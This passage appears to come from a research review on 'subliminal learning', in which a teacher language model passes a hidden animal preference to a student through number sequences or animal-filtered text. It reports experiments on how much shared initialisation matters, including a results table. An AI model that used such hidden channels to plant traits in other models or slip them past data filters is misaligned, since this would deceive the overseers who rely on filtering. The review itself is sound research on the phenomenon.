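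The argument shows that a shared start is sufficient for transfer under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary, because $J'^{\top}J\tau$ could still point in a useful direction if the two networks had learned similar connections. The evidence for necessity comes from experiments in which Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models. For language models, "initialization" usually means the pretrained checkpoint where fine-tuning begins, and models that share a checkpoint are much more closely related than models that share only a random start.

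Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, defend the claim that transfer requires shared initialization. They propose that the link between an animal and certain numbers is a meaningless accident of a model's weights, so only a model with the same accident can decode it. As evidence, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

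The experiment shows that meaningless structure can carry the signal. But teacher and student always shared the added noise, so the experiment can't rule out that independent models could pass on a trait some other way.

### Transfer without shared weights

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the claim of necessity directly by varying what teacher and student had in common. The experiments used Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with about a billion. Each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then wrote number sequences. Students trained on 10,000 of these sequences, while control students trained on numbers from the original, unbiased model.

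For each combination, Tang and colleagues counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only, so it overstates the typical effect where few students succeeded:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: trained checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 |
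| Pythia: random start, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: trained checkpoint | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: random start, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not random start | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

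In every row, transfer occurred more often than expected by chance. Among Pythia models that shared neither a random start nor a data order, 19% of students succeeded, a share that would rarely exceed about 2% by chance. The effect was also specific. In one such test, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points, while no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1.

Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require shared ancestry, but ancestry greatly affects its strength. A shared checkpoint gave by far the most transfer in both families. A shared random start helped in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo, where sharing the training text seems to have mattered slightly more.

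A control experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that the trained weights themselves matter, not just the recipe that produced them. They trained Pythia-160M again with the same random start, data order and training software version, but on different hardware. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that share a random start but not a data order. Small numerical differences presumably made the two runs diverge, as in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

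Tang and colleagues had to train some of the models in the table themselves because of a fault in the PolyPythias collection. Its "weight-seed" models were meant to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their random initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that these models had exactly the same weights as the original after the first training step.

Some rows of the embedding table correspond to no token in the training text, so training only shrinks them towards zero without changing their direction. In the finished models, these rows still pointed in the same direction as the original's starting values, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997. Such unused weights can reveal a shared random start long after the other weights have changed. The three ordinary PolyPythias seeds that Tang and colleagues checked did have different random starts, so this fault doesn't undermine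 comparisons between those runs.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In another set of experiments, shared ancestry gave no consistent advantage. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A filter removed any text that mentioned animals, and the student then adjusted its own probabilities to match the teacher's. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the unrelated teacher than from one built on its own base model.

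This is a weaker test of ancestry because the outputs are still related to the trait. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions bears, and the student can copy that higher probability directly.

Tang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training students on only the teacher's most likely tokens and then removing animal names from those too. Transfer between models built on the same checkpoint fell sharply, but some remained. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Shared ancestry may therefore still matter for the part of the signal that has no obvious connection to the trait.

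### What remains of the claim that ancestry is necessary

The results of the digit experiment and the language model experiments can both be right, because their students had learned very different things beforehand. A student with random weights has learned nothing about digits, so the teacher's ghost outputs are useful only if both networks have the same random features. A pretrained language model has already learned what a dog is. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose animals that their models already tended to favour, so the student only had to strengthen an existing preference. Independent models trained on similar text may also have converged on some of the same associations between numbers and words.

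A simple pattern in the numbers may be enough to activate those associations. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher chose each number. Between models from the same checkpoint, these random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so more of the signal in OLMo depends on the order or context of the numbers. Repeating this test with unrelated teachers and students would help show whether number frequencies also explain the transfer between them.

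The new study was also much more likely to detect a weak effect, because it covered thousands of students with different training settings and looked for unusually high scores instead of relying on averages. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. An experiment with a few students and standard settings could easily have missed this transfer.

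A trait may also fail to pass from one model to another because the teacher is a poor source or the student a poor learner, and this may have contributed to the earlier failures. Tang and colleagues found that some checkpoints pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly, while others do the reverse. Swapping the roles of two models can therefore greatly change the result, even though their relationship is the same in both directions.

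*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. That description fits these results better than a strict requirement of shared ancestry does. A large gain from number sequences alone is still good evidence of a shared checkpoint, because in 95% of the successful pairs of Pythia models with different random starts and data orders, the student gained no more than 9.4 points. Such a gain isn't proof, though, since one student gained 61.1 points from an unrelated teacher.
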